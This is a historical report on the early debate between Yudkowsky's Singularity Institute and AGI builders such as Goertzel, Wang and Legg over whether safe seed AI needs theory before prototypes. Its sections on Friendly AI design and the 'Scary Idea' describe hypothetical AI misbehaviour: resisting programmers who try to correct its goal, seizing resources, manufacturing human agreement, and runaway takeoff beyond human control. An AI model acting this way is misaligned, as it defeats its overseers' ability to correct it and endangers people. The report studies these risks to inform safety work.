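# Theory First or Prototypes First: The Dispute over How to Build a Safe Seed AI

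## Seed AI, Friendly AI and the two positions

The dispute over seed AI is about whether to develop a theory or build prototypes first. It began around 2000 among a small group of people who expected that someone would build a machine able to redesign itself, and that it would far surpass human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence came to hold that researchers must understand in theory how the machine could keep goals that are good for humans before they build it. Ben Goertzel, Pei Wang, Shane Legg and others whose main work was building general AI replied that a sound theory of such machines could only come from working ones. This report calls the two positions "theory first" and "prototypes first". The Institute, a non-profit, dates from July 2000 according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. It became the Machine Intelligence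 Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013.

### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, whereas "narrow" AI handles one kind of task, such as chess. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, editors of the 2007 collection *Artificial General Intelligence*, preferred the phrase to "human-level intelligence", partly because people's competence varies so much between tasks that a single human level is very hard to define.

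Researchers also disagreed about what intelligence is. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012), in a paper setting out the Institute's basic ideas, defined it as the capacity to use resources efficiently to shape the world according to one's preferences. In the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), Wang defined it as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, is intelligent by the Institute's definition but not by Wang's. Wang told Muehlhauser that nobody would ever build the kind of AGI Muehlhauser's paper described. Muehlhauser answered that his definition was broad enough to include Wang's adaptive systems too. The choice of definition affects which safety questions seem important. A researcher who thinks of intelligence as optimisation pictures a machine pursuing fixed goals ever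 more effectively, and wants to know whether somebody chose the right goals. If intelligence is adaptation, the goals will change with experience, so it matters a great deal who raises the machine.

In the announcement *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a Published*, Yudkowsky explained his term "seed AI" as an AI that can understand and rewrite its own source code. In a later definition, reprinted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), he added that true recursive self-improvement appears only after the program has reached significant general intelligence. LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry describes the seed as an initial program with minimal intelligence that becomes more intelligent over many rounds of rewriting itself.

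An example shows how this differs from ordinary machine improvement. A program that searches for faster versions of other programs can speed up a chess program without becoming any faster itself. If it is given its own search routine to improve, each success also speeds up its later searches. Suppose the first search takes ten hours and doubles the search speed. If the next doubling needs the same amount of searching, it takes five hours, the one after that takes two and a half, and infinitely many rounds would fit within twenty hours. But further doublings may be harder to find. If each needs twice as much searching as the last, every round takes ten hours. If each needs four times as much, the second round takes twenty hours and the third takes forty. The program improves its own ability to improve in all three cases, but the improvement is runaway only in the first, where each round is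 shorter than the last.

A hard takeoff is an AI's rise from about human level to far above it, too fast for people to intervene. "Intelligence explosion" is a slightly looser term. Muehlhauser and Salamon use it for a chain of events in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems that far surpass humanity, which leaves open whether people could intervene. Yudkowsky debated the likely speed with the economist Robin Hanson, and their volume collecting the debate includes Yudkowsky's essay "Hard Takeoff".

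Friendly AI, with a capital F, is also Yudkowsky's term. The introductory article *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) defines it for lay readers as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. A well-behaved household robot would meet that definition. The Singularity Institute later gave a more demanding one, AI with benevolent motivations that are "reliably stable under self-improvement", and the dispute centers on this stability requirement. A Friendly seed AI has to behave well now, like the robot, and also pass its good goals on to the successor it designs, which must do the same for the next. This property is known as goal preservation.

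Yudkowsky proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition as the AI's goal. Muehlhauser summarised it as having the AI pursue what people would value if they knew more and were more the people they wish they were. It remained a proposal without a mathematical formulation, and in 2008 readers of Yudkowsky's blog complained that after hundreds of posts he still had not said to whom a Friendly AI would be friendly.

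### What each side held

Advocates of theory first argue that a self-improving machine may reach a point where its makers can no longer correct it. Engineers ordinarily learn from failures, but in this case the first serious failure could leave no chance to try again. If only a small fraction of possible designs would keep goals that humans could live with, a builder who cannot explain why a design belongs to that fraction has no grounds for expecting that it does. On this view, the builder also cannot add safety at the end. Yudkowsky, replying to Legg under his blog post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), wrote that doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI". Most designs that look promising when power is the only goal would therefore be useless for building a safe machine.

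Muehlhauser and Salamon put the policy more mildly. They wanted the world to speed up research on AI safety and slow down research on AI capabilities, so that safe superhuman AGI would arrive before any other kind. One can accept this without believing that every unproven design would be fatal.

The builders based their case on how little anyone knew about these machines. Legg told Yudkowsky that a person who tries to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design will probably miss important things. Wang went further, arguing that an adaptive system's behaviour depends on its experience as much as on its design. In his view, making such a system safe is therefore largely a matter of education, and nobody can work out how to educate a mind without knowing how it works.

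Goertzel gave the position its fullest statement in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), which the technology-ethics institute IEET also carried. He proposed to proceed in four steps:

1. Build early-stage AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot butlers.
2. Study them empirically, their ethics as well as their cognition.
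3. Work towards a solid theory of AGI intelligence and ethics from concepts and experimental data together.
4. Let humanity decide what to do next in the light of that theory. It might go on to a superhuman AI, pause development because of the risks, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies.

The order of these steps narrows the disagreement considerably, because Goertzel also wanted a theory before anyone chose to build a superhuman machine. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about where the theory would come from, and so about whether people could build and study a general system while it was still too weak to be dangerous. Goertzel wrote that his plan would fail if the early systems themselves carried a large risk of hard takeoff, but he did not believe that they did.

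People have often attributed to each side a cruder view than the one it held. The theory-first side still meant to build an AGI eventually. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky challenged his readers to name anyone else who said that they intended to build an AGI, that they could not do so yet because they did not know something, and that they were trying to find it out. Five years later, in a strategy meeting whose transcript Open Philanthropy hosts, he still described the mission as building an AGI, and the strategy as gathering people who could map out all the theoretical problems on the way. Vladimir Nesov, who defended him in the 2008 comments, allowed that thinking through AGI designs could be useful if the purpose was to understand Friendliness and not to make the design run.

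The more careful advocates of theory did not demand certainty either. Goertzel quoted a commenter on his blog who compared anyone building AGI without being "100% sure" of its safety to the perpetrators of the Holocaust. Nesov, by contrast, wrote that if disaster were otherwise almost certain, a plan known to have a 1 per cent chance of success should go ahead, though he required the builder to have real grounds for the 1 per cent. Yudkowsky warmly approved the comment, saying he had wondered who was "channeling" him. Still, the absolutist reading had some basis, since the post on which Nesov and Yudkowsky were commenting contains the sentence "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

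Supporters of prototypes first also took the danger seriously and saw value in theory. Goertzel agreed that AGI could in the worst case wipe out humanity. He concluded that responsible development meant working openly and carefully and "letting experiment and theory grow together". In the 2008 thread he had said that he was glad people were pursuing both theoretical and practical AGI research, though he doubted that theory alone would bring the big breakthroughs. Legg said he aimed to maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI, since that was the one likely to matter. Wang thought guaranteed safety impossible for any adaptive system, but added that researchers should always do their best to make such systems safer.

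Wang's contrast between education and design is also less sharp than it sounds. Muehlhauser said that the most promising approach to Friendly AI he knew of was to build a machine that *learns* human values, and that without more detail he could not tell whether he and Wang disagreed on this point.

### The people

Yudkowsky was the Institute's central thinker and a research fellow there in 2002, and he held the same post at MIRI in 2013. The Institute hired Muehlhauser much later, in September 2011. As its executive director, he began writing up its positions and debating them publicly with AGI researchers.

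Goertzel ran the AGI company Novamente, founded the AGI conference series and led OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that started from Novamente's code. Wang worked on AGI at Temple University and was chief executive editor of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. Legg, a theorist of machine intelligence, co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind two years after his exchange with Yudkowsky. He took the risks of AI seriously. David Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reported on a talk Legg gave to about fifty people at Birkbeck College in London on 31 October 2009. Its last slide set out what Legg called "the Halloween Scenario".

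Bill Hibbard, an emeritus senior scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and author of *Super-Intelligent Machines*, fits neither camp. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* faulted the Institute in May 2003 for neglecting the political process, and he still held this view in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012). He wanted more safety research and was doing some himself, on how to define an AI's goals mathematically. But he thought capabilities research could not be slowed, and he worried more about a machine that served a few rich and powerful owners against everyone else than about one that failed to learn human values.

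Three more people joined the argument in 2013. Holden Karnofsky was co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford.

### The exchanges

Most of the argument between these people was public or soon became public, much of it in informal posts on mailing lists and blogs.

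- From 6 February 2000: the SL4 mailing list. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the most startling grade of future technology. A participant recalls, in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, that Yudkowsky split it off from an older list, Extropians, and that AGI was its big subject. A message by Justin Corwin (2005) gives the flavour. He was answering Michael Wilson, who expected the first AGI to come from one "mad genius" architect, and he objected that the parts of complex software interact in ways that surprise even the person who designed them.
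- Around the start of October 2008: the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, in which Yudkowsky had explained why he was not ready to write code. Legg and Goertzel both took part.
- 29 October 2010: Goertzel's "Scary Idea" post. The title is his name for the claim that advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. The wording is Goertzel's too; he said he had tried to put the idea fairly, and that he had found no clear written argument for it.
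- January to April 2012: Muehlhauser's written dialogues. The one with Goertzel opened on 13 January, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), and resumed on 11 April in *Part 2*. The dialogue with Wang ran from 7 to 20 April, and the one with Hibbard began on 8 April.
- 27 October 2013: a meeting on MIRI's strategy between Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei.

MIRI published an edited 62-page transcript of the 2013 meeting and a short summary of the disagreements. Steinhardt drafted the summary. Yudkowsky felt that it expressed several of his views poorly and wrote his own versions, which went in largely unchanged. Steinhardt kept his original statements for the other side. All five participants approved the result, so it is a good guide to how each camp wanted to present its views, though Karnofsky's and Amodei's are mostly in Steinhardt's words.

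### How close the camps were

The two sides were colleagues before they became opponents, and to some extent they remained colleagues. Yudkowsky wrote *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a paper on how to build a general mind from its parts, for the AGI book that Goertzel and Pennachin were editing. It fills more than a hundred pages of the book, which came out in 2007.

The tie became financial in 2008, when the Institute and Novamente together provided the seed funding for OpenCog. Yudkowsky told his readers that year that he was not ready to write code, but his Institute was helping to pay for OpenCog's. Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the Institute, though by his own account he never directed any research there apart from OpenCog. People occasionally talked of working in a more unified way, but nothing came of it.

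The arrangement faded when Tyler Emerson handed the leadership of the Institute to Michael Vassar. The Institute decided that OpenCog no longer fit its focus, and after some delay Goertzel gave up his title, which involved no work. In his 2010 post he described this without bitterness and called it ordinary for a small start-up organisation. He was still an adviser to the Institute at the time, and he sat with Vassar on the board of Humanity+, a transhumanist association that Goertzel chaired.

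The camps also agreed on most of what they expected from the future. Muehlhauser opened each of the 2012 dialogues with six statements that he and his guest agreed on, including that AGI is likely this century, that it could destroy humanity or be the best thing that ever happens to it, and that a good outcome will take careful effort. Wang accepted them subject to what "AGI" meant, and Hibbard with the reservation that predictions are uncertain. Some builders outside this circle also respected the Institute's warnings. In a conversation recorded by Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the investor Jaan Tallinn recalled that Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, told an Oxford conference that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

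The dispute became public in 2010, after Goertzel posted about the AGI project he was working on and many commenters influenced by the Institute said they hoped OpenCog would fail before it killed everybody. He wrote the "Scary Idea" post in response. When Muehlhauser asked him about it in 2012, Goertzel was careful to say that the Institute's principals had not been among the commenters. He said he had "agreed to disagree" with the principals.

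## How the Singularity Institute moved from building to theory

Yudkowsky at first wanted to build a self-improving AI. He announced a half-finished design for one on a mailing list in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (1998). The following June, someone asked whether he had begun to build it. In *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, Yudkowsky (1999) answered that he had been thinking about it a lot, since it was his life goal.

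### The plan to write a seed AI

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) used "Singularity" to mean the creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. He wanted a seed AI to bring this about, improving itself until it could decide what to do next. He set 2010, or preferably 2005, as a deadline rather than a forecast. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race and that a superhuman AI had to arrive first, so the main danger in this plan was delay.

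Volunteers were to write the core of the AI as open-source software. Programmers would use early versions as an intelligent debugger, and the savings would attract an industry that kept improving the system. Yudkowsky's model was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb. He considered it the best existing example of a seed AI and thought matching it would be enough for the first stages.

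He founded the Singularity Institute with the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins in July 2000, and the plan soon shrank. In a note added to the document, Yudkowsky explained that a private research team would now design the seed AI in three stages, without open-source development and perhaps without an industry. He believed he understood seed AI better than before and could build one with fewer resources. When he released a new version of the design that May, he wrote in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000) that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived." So the Institute already had a theory when it planned to build, but the theory was about how to make a mind work.

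In July 2001 the Institute launched Flare, a programming language for AI work, under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin. Yudkowsky explained in KurzweilAI's *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001) that Flare would store programs and their data in the same format, so that an AI could inspect and alter its own source code. The project was still working on the specification and hoped to write its first line of code in late August. The AI itself was further off, and *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gave the first two milestones for the machine described in *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, the 2001 successor to Yudkowsky's earlier design papers. The parts first had to work in isolation, and then had to work together to produce a single "choreographed" thought, which the programmers had worked out completely in advance.

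Yudkowsky gave a fuller account of the intended machine in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, his 2002 paper for Goertzel and Pennachin's book. He argued that AI had failed because researchers kept looking for one simple principle behind intelligence, a habit he called "physics envy". He thought a mind needed many specialised, interdependent parts, which he arranged on five levels: code, sensory modalities such as vision, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. The first version would be a complete but very stupid mind. It would have a sense for program code, much as people have a sense of sight, because human programmers lack one and so work like a blind painter placing one pixel at a time.

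The paper divides the machine's growth into stages. At first the AI could do no more for its own code than an optimising compiler, a tool that speeds up a program without changing its design. Then it would understand and improve a few of its components. Later it would take over a significant part of the work, although nearly all progress would still depend on the programmers' creativity. After that it would make the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, but less well. Open-ended self-improvement would come after these stages, beginning when the gains from one round were large enough to reveal the improvements needed for the next. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knew where this point was, or how fast progress would be after it.

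Despite this ignorance, Yudkowsky intended in 2002 to try to build a mind as soon as the Institute found funding. He called building AI the "acid test" of his theory, which is close to what Goertzel would later tell him about the value of working systems.

### The design in *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky (2001) had devoted almost a book to safety, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which Goertzel praised in a blurb as "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". The work starts from two restrictions. A solution must not depend on the AI remaining limited or believing something false, because it would eventually fail. The designer should also assume that nobody will be able to restrain the AI by force. Together these restrictions rule out most of what people usually mean by control, so the AI has to want to behave well and to want its makers to correct their mistakes.

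Its goal system has Friendliness at the top. Every other goal is a subgoal, which the AI pursues only because it predicts that this will serve Friendliness. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference between goals and predictions with an imaginary planet where two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents but disagree about which side causes fewer. A Friendly traffic controller would direct cars to whichever side proved safer, and new evidence would change its instructions but not its goal. The AI should likewise value self-improvement only as a means. Yudkowsky also analysed "subgoal stomp", a failure in which a subgoal displaces the goal it was supposed to serve.

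A more unusual part of the design allows for errors in the top goal itself. Under what Yudkowsky called external reference semantics, the AI treats the description of Friendliness in its memory as an approximation to something outside itself, and what the programmers tell it as evidence about that thing. He discussed the fear that an AI asked to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, would convert the solar system into computing hardware. If the AI's goal is simply the stored instruction, a programmer who tries to change it is an obstacle, because the change would make the AI less likely to find the proof. But an AI that treats the instruction as evidence about what the programmers want has a reason to stop when they become alarmed, because their alarm is better evidence.

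Two more mechanisms extend this to errors that the programmers have not noticed. With "shaper/anchor semantics", the AI looks for the principles that shaped the programmers' particular moral judgements. With "causal validity semantics", it examines the process that created it, so that it gives no weight to a goal that entered the code through, for example, a typing error. Yudkowsky's ideal was an AI that would do the Friendly thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that was. If a later researcher wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, based on a completely different philosophy, the ideal AI would redesign itself to follow that book.

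With this design, the programmers can be wrong about ethics as long as they are right about how the machine should learn from them. If they get that part wrong, the machine will also misinterpret their corrections, and nothing inside it will reliably reveal the fault.

Yudkowsky therefore added safeguards. "Injunctions" would make the AI avoid certain actions even when its own reasoning in a particular case favoured them. In "wisdom tournaments" it would practise making decisions with parts of its mind deliberately disabled or impaired, to test whether it still chose well. A hardware "flight recorder" would preserve the history of its development. "Singularity-safing" meant preparing in case takeoff came earlier than the programmers expected.

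The Institute also wanted other projects to take precautions, and it issued separate *Guidelines on Friendly AI*, with the book as background. The guidelines included features that a project might need to install early for "forward compatibility", so that a more capable version of the AI could use them later. Yudkowsky thought that both regulation and giving up AI research would be harmful, and recommended selective support for projects instead.

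None of this required anyone to stop building AI. The plan had a chapter on teaching the AI Friendliness as it developed, which resembled the education Wang later recommended. Goertzel's praise is easy to understand, because in 2001 Yudkowsky was proposing to build a general AI and make it safe along the way.

### The change of 2002

Yudkowsky writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that he abandoned that plan in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realised what they would have done. He had reasoned in those early years that a superintelligence would probably discover moral value if it existed, and that if it didn't, a world destroyed by AI would be no worse than the present one. He had also believed the Singularity was invulnerable because a superintelligence would be too smart to go wrong. By 2001 he had accepted that Friendliness needed deliberate work, but he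 wrote that failure still did not seem real to him, just as a car crash does not seem real to a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt.

The idea of an optimization process changed Yudkowsky's mind. An optimization process is anything that steers events towards outcomes that rank high by some standard, such as natural selection or a person making plans. The idea separates how powerfully a process steers from what it steers towards, so greater intelligence does not guarantee a better target. Yudkowsky concluded that the outcomes he wanted were a very small fraction of all the possible ones, and that he did not know how to bring them about. When other AGI researchers told him that he could not be sure their designs would fail, he compared this to asking how he could be so sure that they would not win the lottery.

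He also rejected the argument from competition, which he had once used himself. Being more careful than all its rivals may be a reason to prefer a project, but it does not make the project's design work. He wrote that he was "not being graded on a curve". He had to say that he was not ready to write code, and he thought a researcher who said this would lose a great deal of status in a field that respected running programs.

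Yudkowsky's argument has a gap. He said he had been able to argue for going ahead only because he did not know the rules, since a person who does not know them cannot estimate the penalty for ignorance. But that person cannot easily estimate the size of the target either. To show that the target was small, Yudkowsky needed some knowledge of how minds and their goals work, and in the post he mostly just reports that he had acquired it.

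The evidence from the time is stronger for the move from building to theory than for its date or suddenness. In a companion post, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky warned that he was unsure of the order of these events and even of the year, and that people who had been there had already corrected him once. A reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* quoted a passage from 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, and offered them his ideas if someone would provide at least a hundred million dollars a year. He added that the Institute worked on AI because nobody was paying enough attention to such projects and computers kept getting faster. The passage does not mention a decision to stop building, and the reader could not tell whether it came before or after Yudkowsky's realisation.

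Yudkowsky still planned to build a mind at some point in 2002, as his paper from that year shows. He later told readers to treat everything he had written up to 2001 as the work of a different person, and called his writing from 2002 and 2003 "an iffy call". This evidence fits a change over a year or two at least as well as a sudden one. The Institute as a whole did not give up on building either, and it helped to fund OpenCog in 2008.

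Some readers of the 2008 post thought Yudkowsky had talked himself out of doing anything useful. One compared him to someone who spends a lifetime preparing to write the Great American Novel without writing a page. Nick Tarleton replied that this approach sounds much better if a bad novel could destroy the world. Goertzel objected more mildly to Yudkowsky's challenge to name anyone else who meant to build an AGI but was still working out how. He replied that the field already called this "theoretical AI research" and that plenty of academics did it, though their motives were a little different from Yudkowsky's.

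### What a Friendly AI should want

The 2001 design explained how an AI could correct its idea of Friendliness but left open what the correct idea was. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an answer, which he presented as an update to the part of his theory that described the objective. He joked that it should not become badly obsolete until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and later added that it had taken two days.

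The proposal starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and cares about Fred gives him box B. Yudkowsky applied the same idea to humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more carefully (the "extrapolated" part). It would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted (the "coherent" part). The programmers would not have to write down the right morality or lock their own errors into the future.

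In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a reader asked whose views would count, those of people who love technology or people who hate it. Another answered that people who disagree now may not disagree after extrapolation, because much of the conflict comes from differences in culture and knowledge. The proposal depends heavily on this being true. If well-informed people still wanted incompatible things, the AI would have little to act on, or its programmers would have to decide whose wishes prevailed.

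Goertzel considered the scheme infeasible. No programmer could calculate how billions of people would change if they knew more. Yudkowsky's proposal left that calculation to the superintelligence, but someone still had to specify exactly what it should calculate. The choice of goal also made prototypes less useful to Yudkowsky. An early AI with the abilities of a toddler could not extrapolate anyone's wishes, so its behaviour would provide little evidence about whether doing so was the right goal for a superhuman AI.

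### Choosing a design by theory

By 2008 Yudkowsky had turned his change of mind into a general argument in the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He published a shorter version, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, in 2012. Both open with the warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it.

Yudkowsky argued that "AI" covers a vast range of possible minds, so hardly anything is true of all of them. People who predict that superhuman AI will cure every disease or exterminate us usually show only that it could. He called this the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. A superintelligence could build enormous cheesecakes, but it does not follow that the future will be full of them. What a machine does depends on its target as well as its power, and its makers have to choose a design with the right target.

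Yudkowsky wanted AI researchers to use a rigorous theory to select a design before they built it. This reversed his position of 2002, when building was to be the test of the theory. He wanted them to work as engineers do when they need a circuit that multiplies numbers. Engineers choose a circuit they understand well enough to know that it multiplies, rather than picking one at random and testing it. One might object that nobody can predict what a mind smarter than its makers will do. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science, shows that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some given non-trivial property. But engineers rarely need such a method, because they only have to understand the design they choose.

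Yudkowsky distinguished two ways to fail. In a philosophical failure, the makers choose the wrong goal and the machine achieves it. In a technical failure, they wrongly assume that a system that worked in testing will work elsewhere. He illustrated the second with a story about a neural network trained to pick out photographs containing camouflaged tanks. It seemed to work until someone noticed that the tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days, and that the network had learned to recognise the weather. He admitted that the story might be apocryphal but insisted that such failures were a serious problem in practice.

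Yudkowsky applied the lesson to Hibbard's 2001 suggestion that machines should learn to recognise human happiness and find it rewarding. He argued that a superhuman machine trained on smiling faces might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiles. Hibbard replied that the tank story does not apply to reinforcement learning in general, because such a system keeps learning from the results of its actions. He had also replaced the proposal in 2004 with one in which the machine would keep learning to recognise happiness from people's expressions of agreement. That would help as long as people could still correct the machine and it could not manufacture their agreement, so the disagreement depends on how long people can correct it.

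The philosopher Colin Allen, whose reply appeared with *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, objected that engineers do not work as Yudkowsky described. They start with earlier designs and improve them through repeated testing and refinement. Allen could hardly fault the warnings about the two kinds of failure, but he found them about as practical as a stockbroker's advice to buy low and sell high. Yudkowsky could accept this account of engineering and still reply that testing and refinement only work when the engineer survives the failures. Allen also pointed out that an AI which reasons explicitly from the top down may fail in different ways from one whose behaviour emerges from many small processes, so the risks may depend on how engineers actually get to superhuman AI. This objection is harder to answer from the chapter, because a theory for choosing safe designs has to be about some kind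 of machine and Yudkowsky had not said which kind.

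## The argument that an unproven design would probably be fatal

Goertzel had to put together the argument for the Scary Idea himself, from conversations and from what people around the Institute had posted online. His 2010 version, as IEET published it, has four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is fragile as well as complex, so an AGI with roughly human values may quickly drift into having little or no respect for them.
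3. Once AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless it starts from a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff is highly likely to produce an AGI that does not respect humans' right to exist.

Goertzel thought the argument made sense for anyone who accepted these premises. He found the premise about random minds reasonably plausible but was not convinced of it, and he agreed much less with the other three.

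The argument's conclusion follows from its two premises about takeoff, that one is coming and that it would end badly. The premises about random minds and fragile values are meant to explain why it would end badly. A critic who refutes the random-mind premise therefore removes one reason for believing the Scary Idea but does not show that it is false.

In 2013 the Institute, by then renamed MIRI, published *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, which includes three of Goertzel's four premises in some form. On takeoff, MIRI held that a sufficiently smart AI could make large gains from things it can do quickly, such as improving its own algorithms or buying or stealing computer time, and that it would reach very high levels of intelligence before it ran out of such options. On random minds, it held that a superintelligence with randomly generated preferences would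 do nothing that humans consider worthwhile. Its "fragility of value" thesis concerned goals that are slightly wrong from the start, whereas Goertzel's premise concerns goals that drift.

MIRI's list has no equivalent of the premise about provably Friendly designs. MIRI worried that no one knew how to create a self-modifying AI with "known, stable preferences". It thought that a machine programmed with a collection of good-sounding goals would lead to a bad outcome, and that building a Friendly AI would take a large but limited amount of extra work. Goertzel's doubt that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe does not answer this worry, because an AI's preferences can be unknown and unstable whether or not a proof is possible.

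### Random minds and designed minds

Anna Salamon, Muehlhauser's co-author, used the random-mind argument in 2010 as a guest lecturer in a class that Goertzel and his father were teaching at Rutgers University. Goertzel recalled in his dialogue with Muehlhauser that she told the students a superhuman AGI would almost surely destroy humanity unless it was carefully based on an explicit theory of Friendliness. When he asked why, she said that a random mind had effectively no chance of being friendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He and others wanted to give a machine a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like way of thinking, raise it with care and bring it into society. Salamon then retreated to the point that some risk remained and the stakes were very high. Goertzel said he had been through much the same exchange with five other people from the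 Institute's circle, including Yudkowsky.

Goertzel's objection is correct as a limited point, because nearly every possible arrangement of aircraft parts would fail to fly, and airliners fly anyway. But the rarity of good designs gives some idea of how much designers have to get right. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe mind needs twenty features, and that a random design has an even, independent chance of getting each one right. About one random design in a million would have all twenty right. Designers who get each feature right nine times out of ten would succeed in about 12 per cent of their attempts. That is more than a hundred thousand times the random rate, but they would still usually fail. If they got each feature right ninety-nine times out of a hundred, they would succeed in about 82 per cent. The outcome depends on how many features matter, how reliable the designers are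 and whether they can find and repair their mistakes, and neither Salamon's argument nor Goertzel's reply establishes any of these.

*Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, a draft posted on LessWrong in March 2012, addressed Goertzel's objection directly. It argued that the difficulty lies in concepts, because an AGI may have trouble forming a model of the world like the one people have. If so, careful teaching might not be enough. Teachers could explain kindness with many good examples, and the machine could still form a concept that fits all of them but differs from kindness in cases nobody thought to include.

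Responding to Yudkowsky's reasoning, Econlib (2016) called the point that AGI is "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, because no creature, group or species is automatically nice. Econlib argued that the case for worry needs a stronger premise, that AIs have a real chance of being dangerously un-nice. It found this plausible, but only because many governments would build such AIs on purpose, and it considered that no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist. The correction to the logic is fair, but the comparison with governments is less convincing, because even a bad government needs large numbers of people to work and fight for it, and a sufficiently capable machine might not.

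Goertzel's second reason for hope was that intelligence itself might favour good values. In 2010 he only suggested that broad intelligence may bring a sense of connection with the universe that discourages a mind from "squashing other sentiences", and he was no more certain of this than of the opposite. By 2012 he was arguing that a highly intelligent machine would be very unlikely to keep a goal as stupid as turning every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse, though he admitted he had no rigorous definition of a stupid goal.

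The opposing view is the orthogonality thesis, which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. In his review, *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), Goertzel focused on the words "in principle". He pointed out that classical thermodynamics in principle allows a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, and nobody worries about that. He wanted to know which goals very intelligent minds would be likely to have in practice.

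The thesis rebuts the claim that any sufficiently intelligent machine must be good. It doesn't show how likely a particular project is to build a bad one, so Goertzel was right that it cannot support the Scary Idea alone. But his view that intelligence and goals go together in practice also needs evidence. Without it, the reasonable position is that nobody knows whether greater intelligence would make a machine's goals better or worse.

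In 2025 Goertzel offered some evidence that values are linked to intelligence. Mammals, he wrote, are generally more intelligent than reptiles and also show more warmth, and humans extend their compassion more widely than most other mammals. This is suggestive, but mammals also nurse their young, and many live in groups. Their compassion may come from that history rather than their intelligence, and if so, a machine without the history might not acquire it. Goertzel also pointed out that training can influence the behaviour of large language models, the systems behind current chatbots. This supports his hope that machines can learn values, but it gives less support to a link between values and intelligence. If training can change a model's values without changing its abilities, the two are separable, as Bostrom claimed.

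LessWrong readers of Goertzel's essay had argued over a more hard-headed version of the idea in 2010. One of them claimed that beyond a certain point intelligence requires empathy, because a machine that wiped out humanity would lose endless opportunities for mutually beneficial cooperation. Someone asked him how much empathy he had for an *E. coli* bacterium. Others appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker partner, since nobody has time to do everything. But the principle compares trading with leaving the partner alone, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out that a machine could have a third option, to convert the partner into something more useful. Trade would then protect humans only as long as it was worth more to the machine than the land, energy and matter that humans use.

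### Whether human value is fragile

MIRI explained fragility by comparing a goal system to a telephone number. A caller who gets nine of the ten digits right does not reach someone 90 per cent similar to the person they wanted. Similarly, a goal system that is 90 per cent right may produce a future with almost none of the value. MIRI imagined aliens who share nearly all human values but are much less prone to boredom. They might devote most of their computing power to replaying a single wonderful experience, with slightly different pixel colours each time.

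Goertzel doubted that value is particularly fragile. He agreed with Yudkowsky that human values are complex, and also thought they were nebulous. They have changed throughout history and already take many forms, and he expected them to keep changing alongside AGI.

History is weaker evidence for robustness than it seems. The people who held all those different values were humans who got bored, had friends and depended on one another, so their example cannot show what happens when boredom or compassion is missing altogether. The telephone number is also only an analogy, and many things lose value gradually, so that a map missing a tenth of its streets, for example, is still useful.

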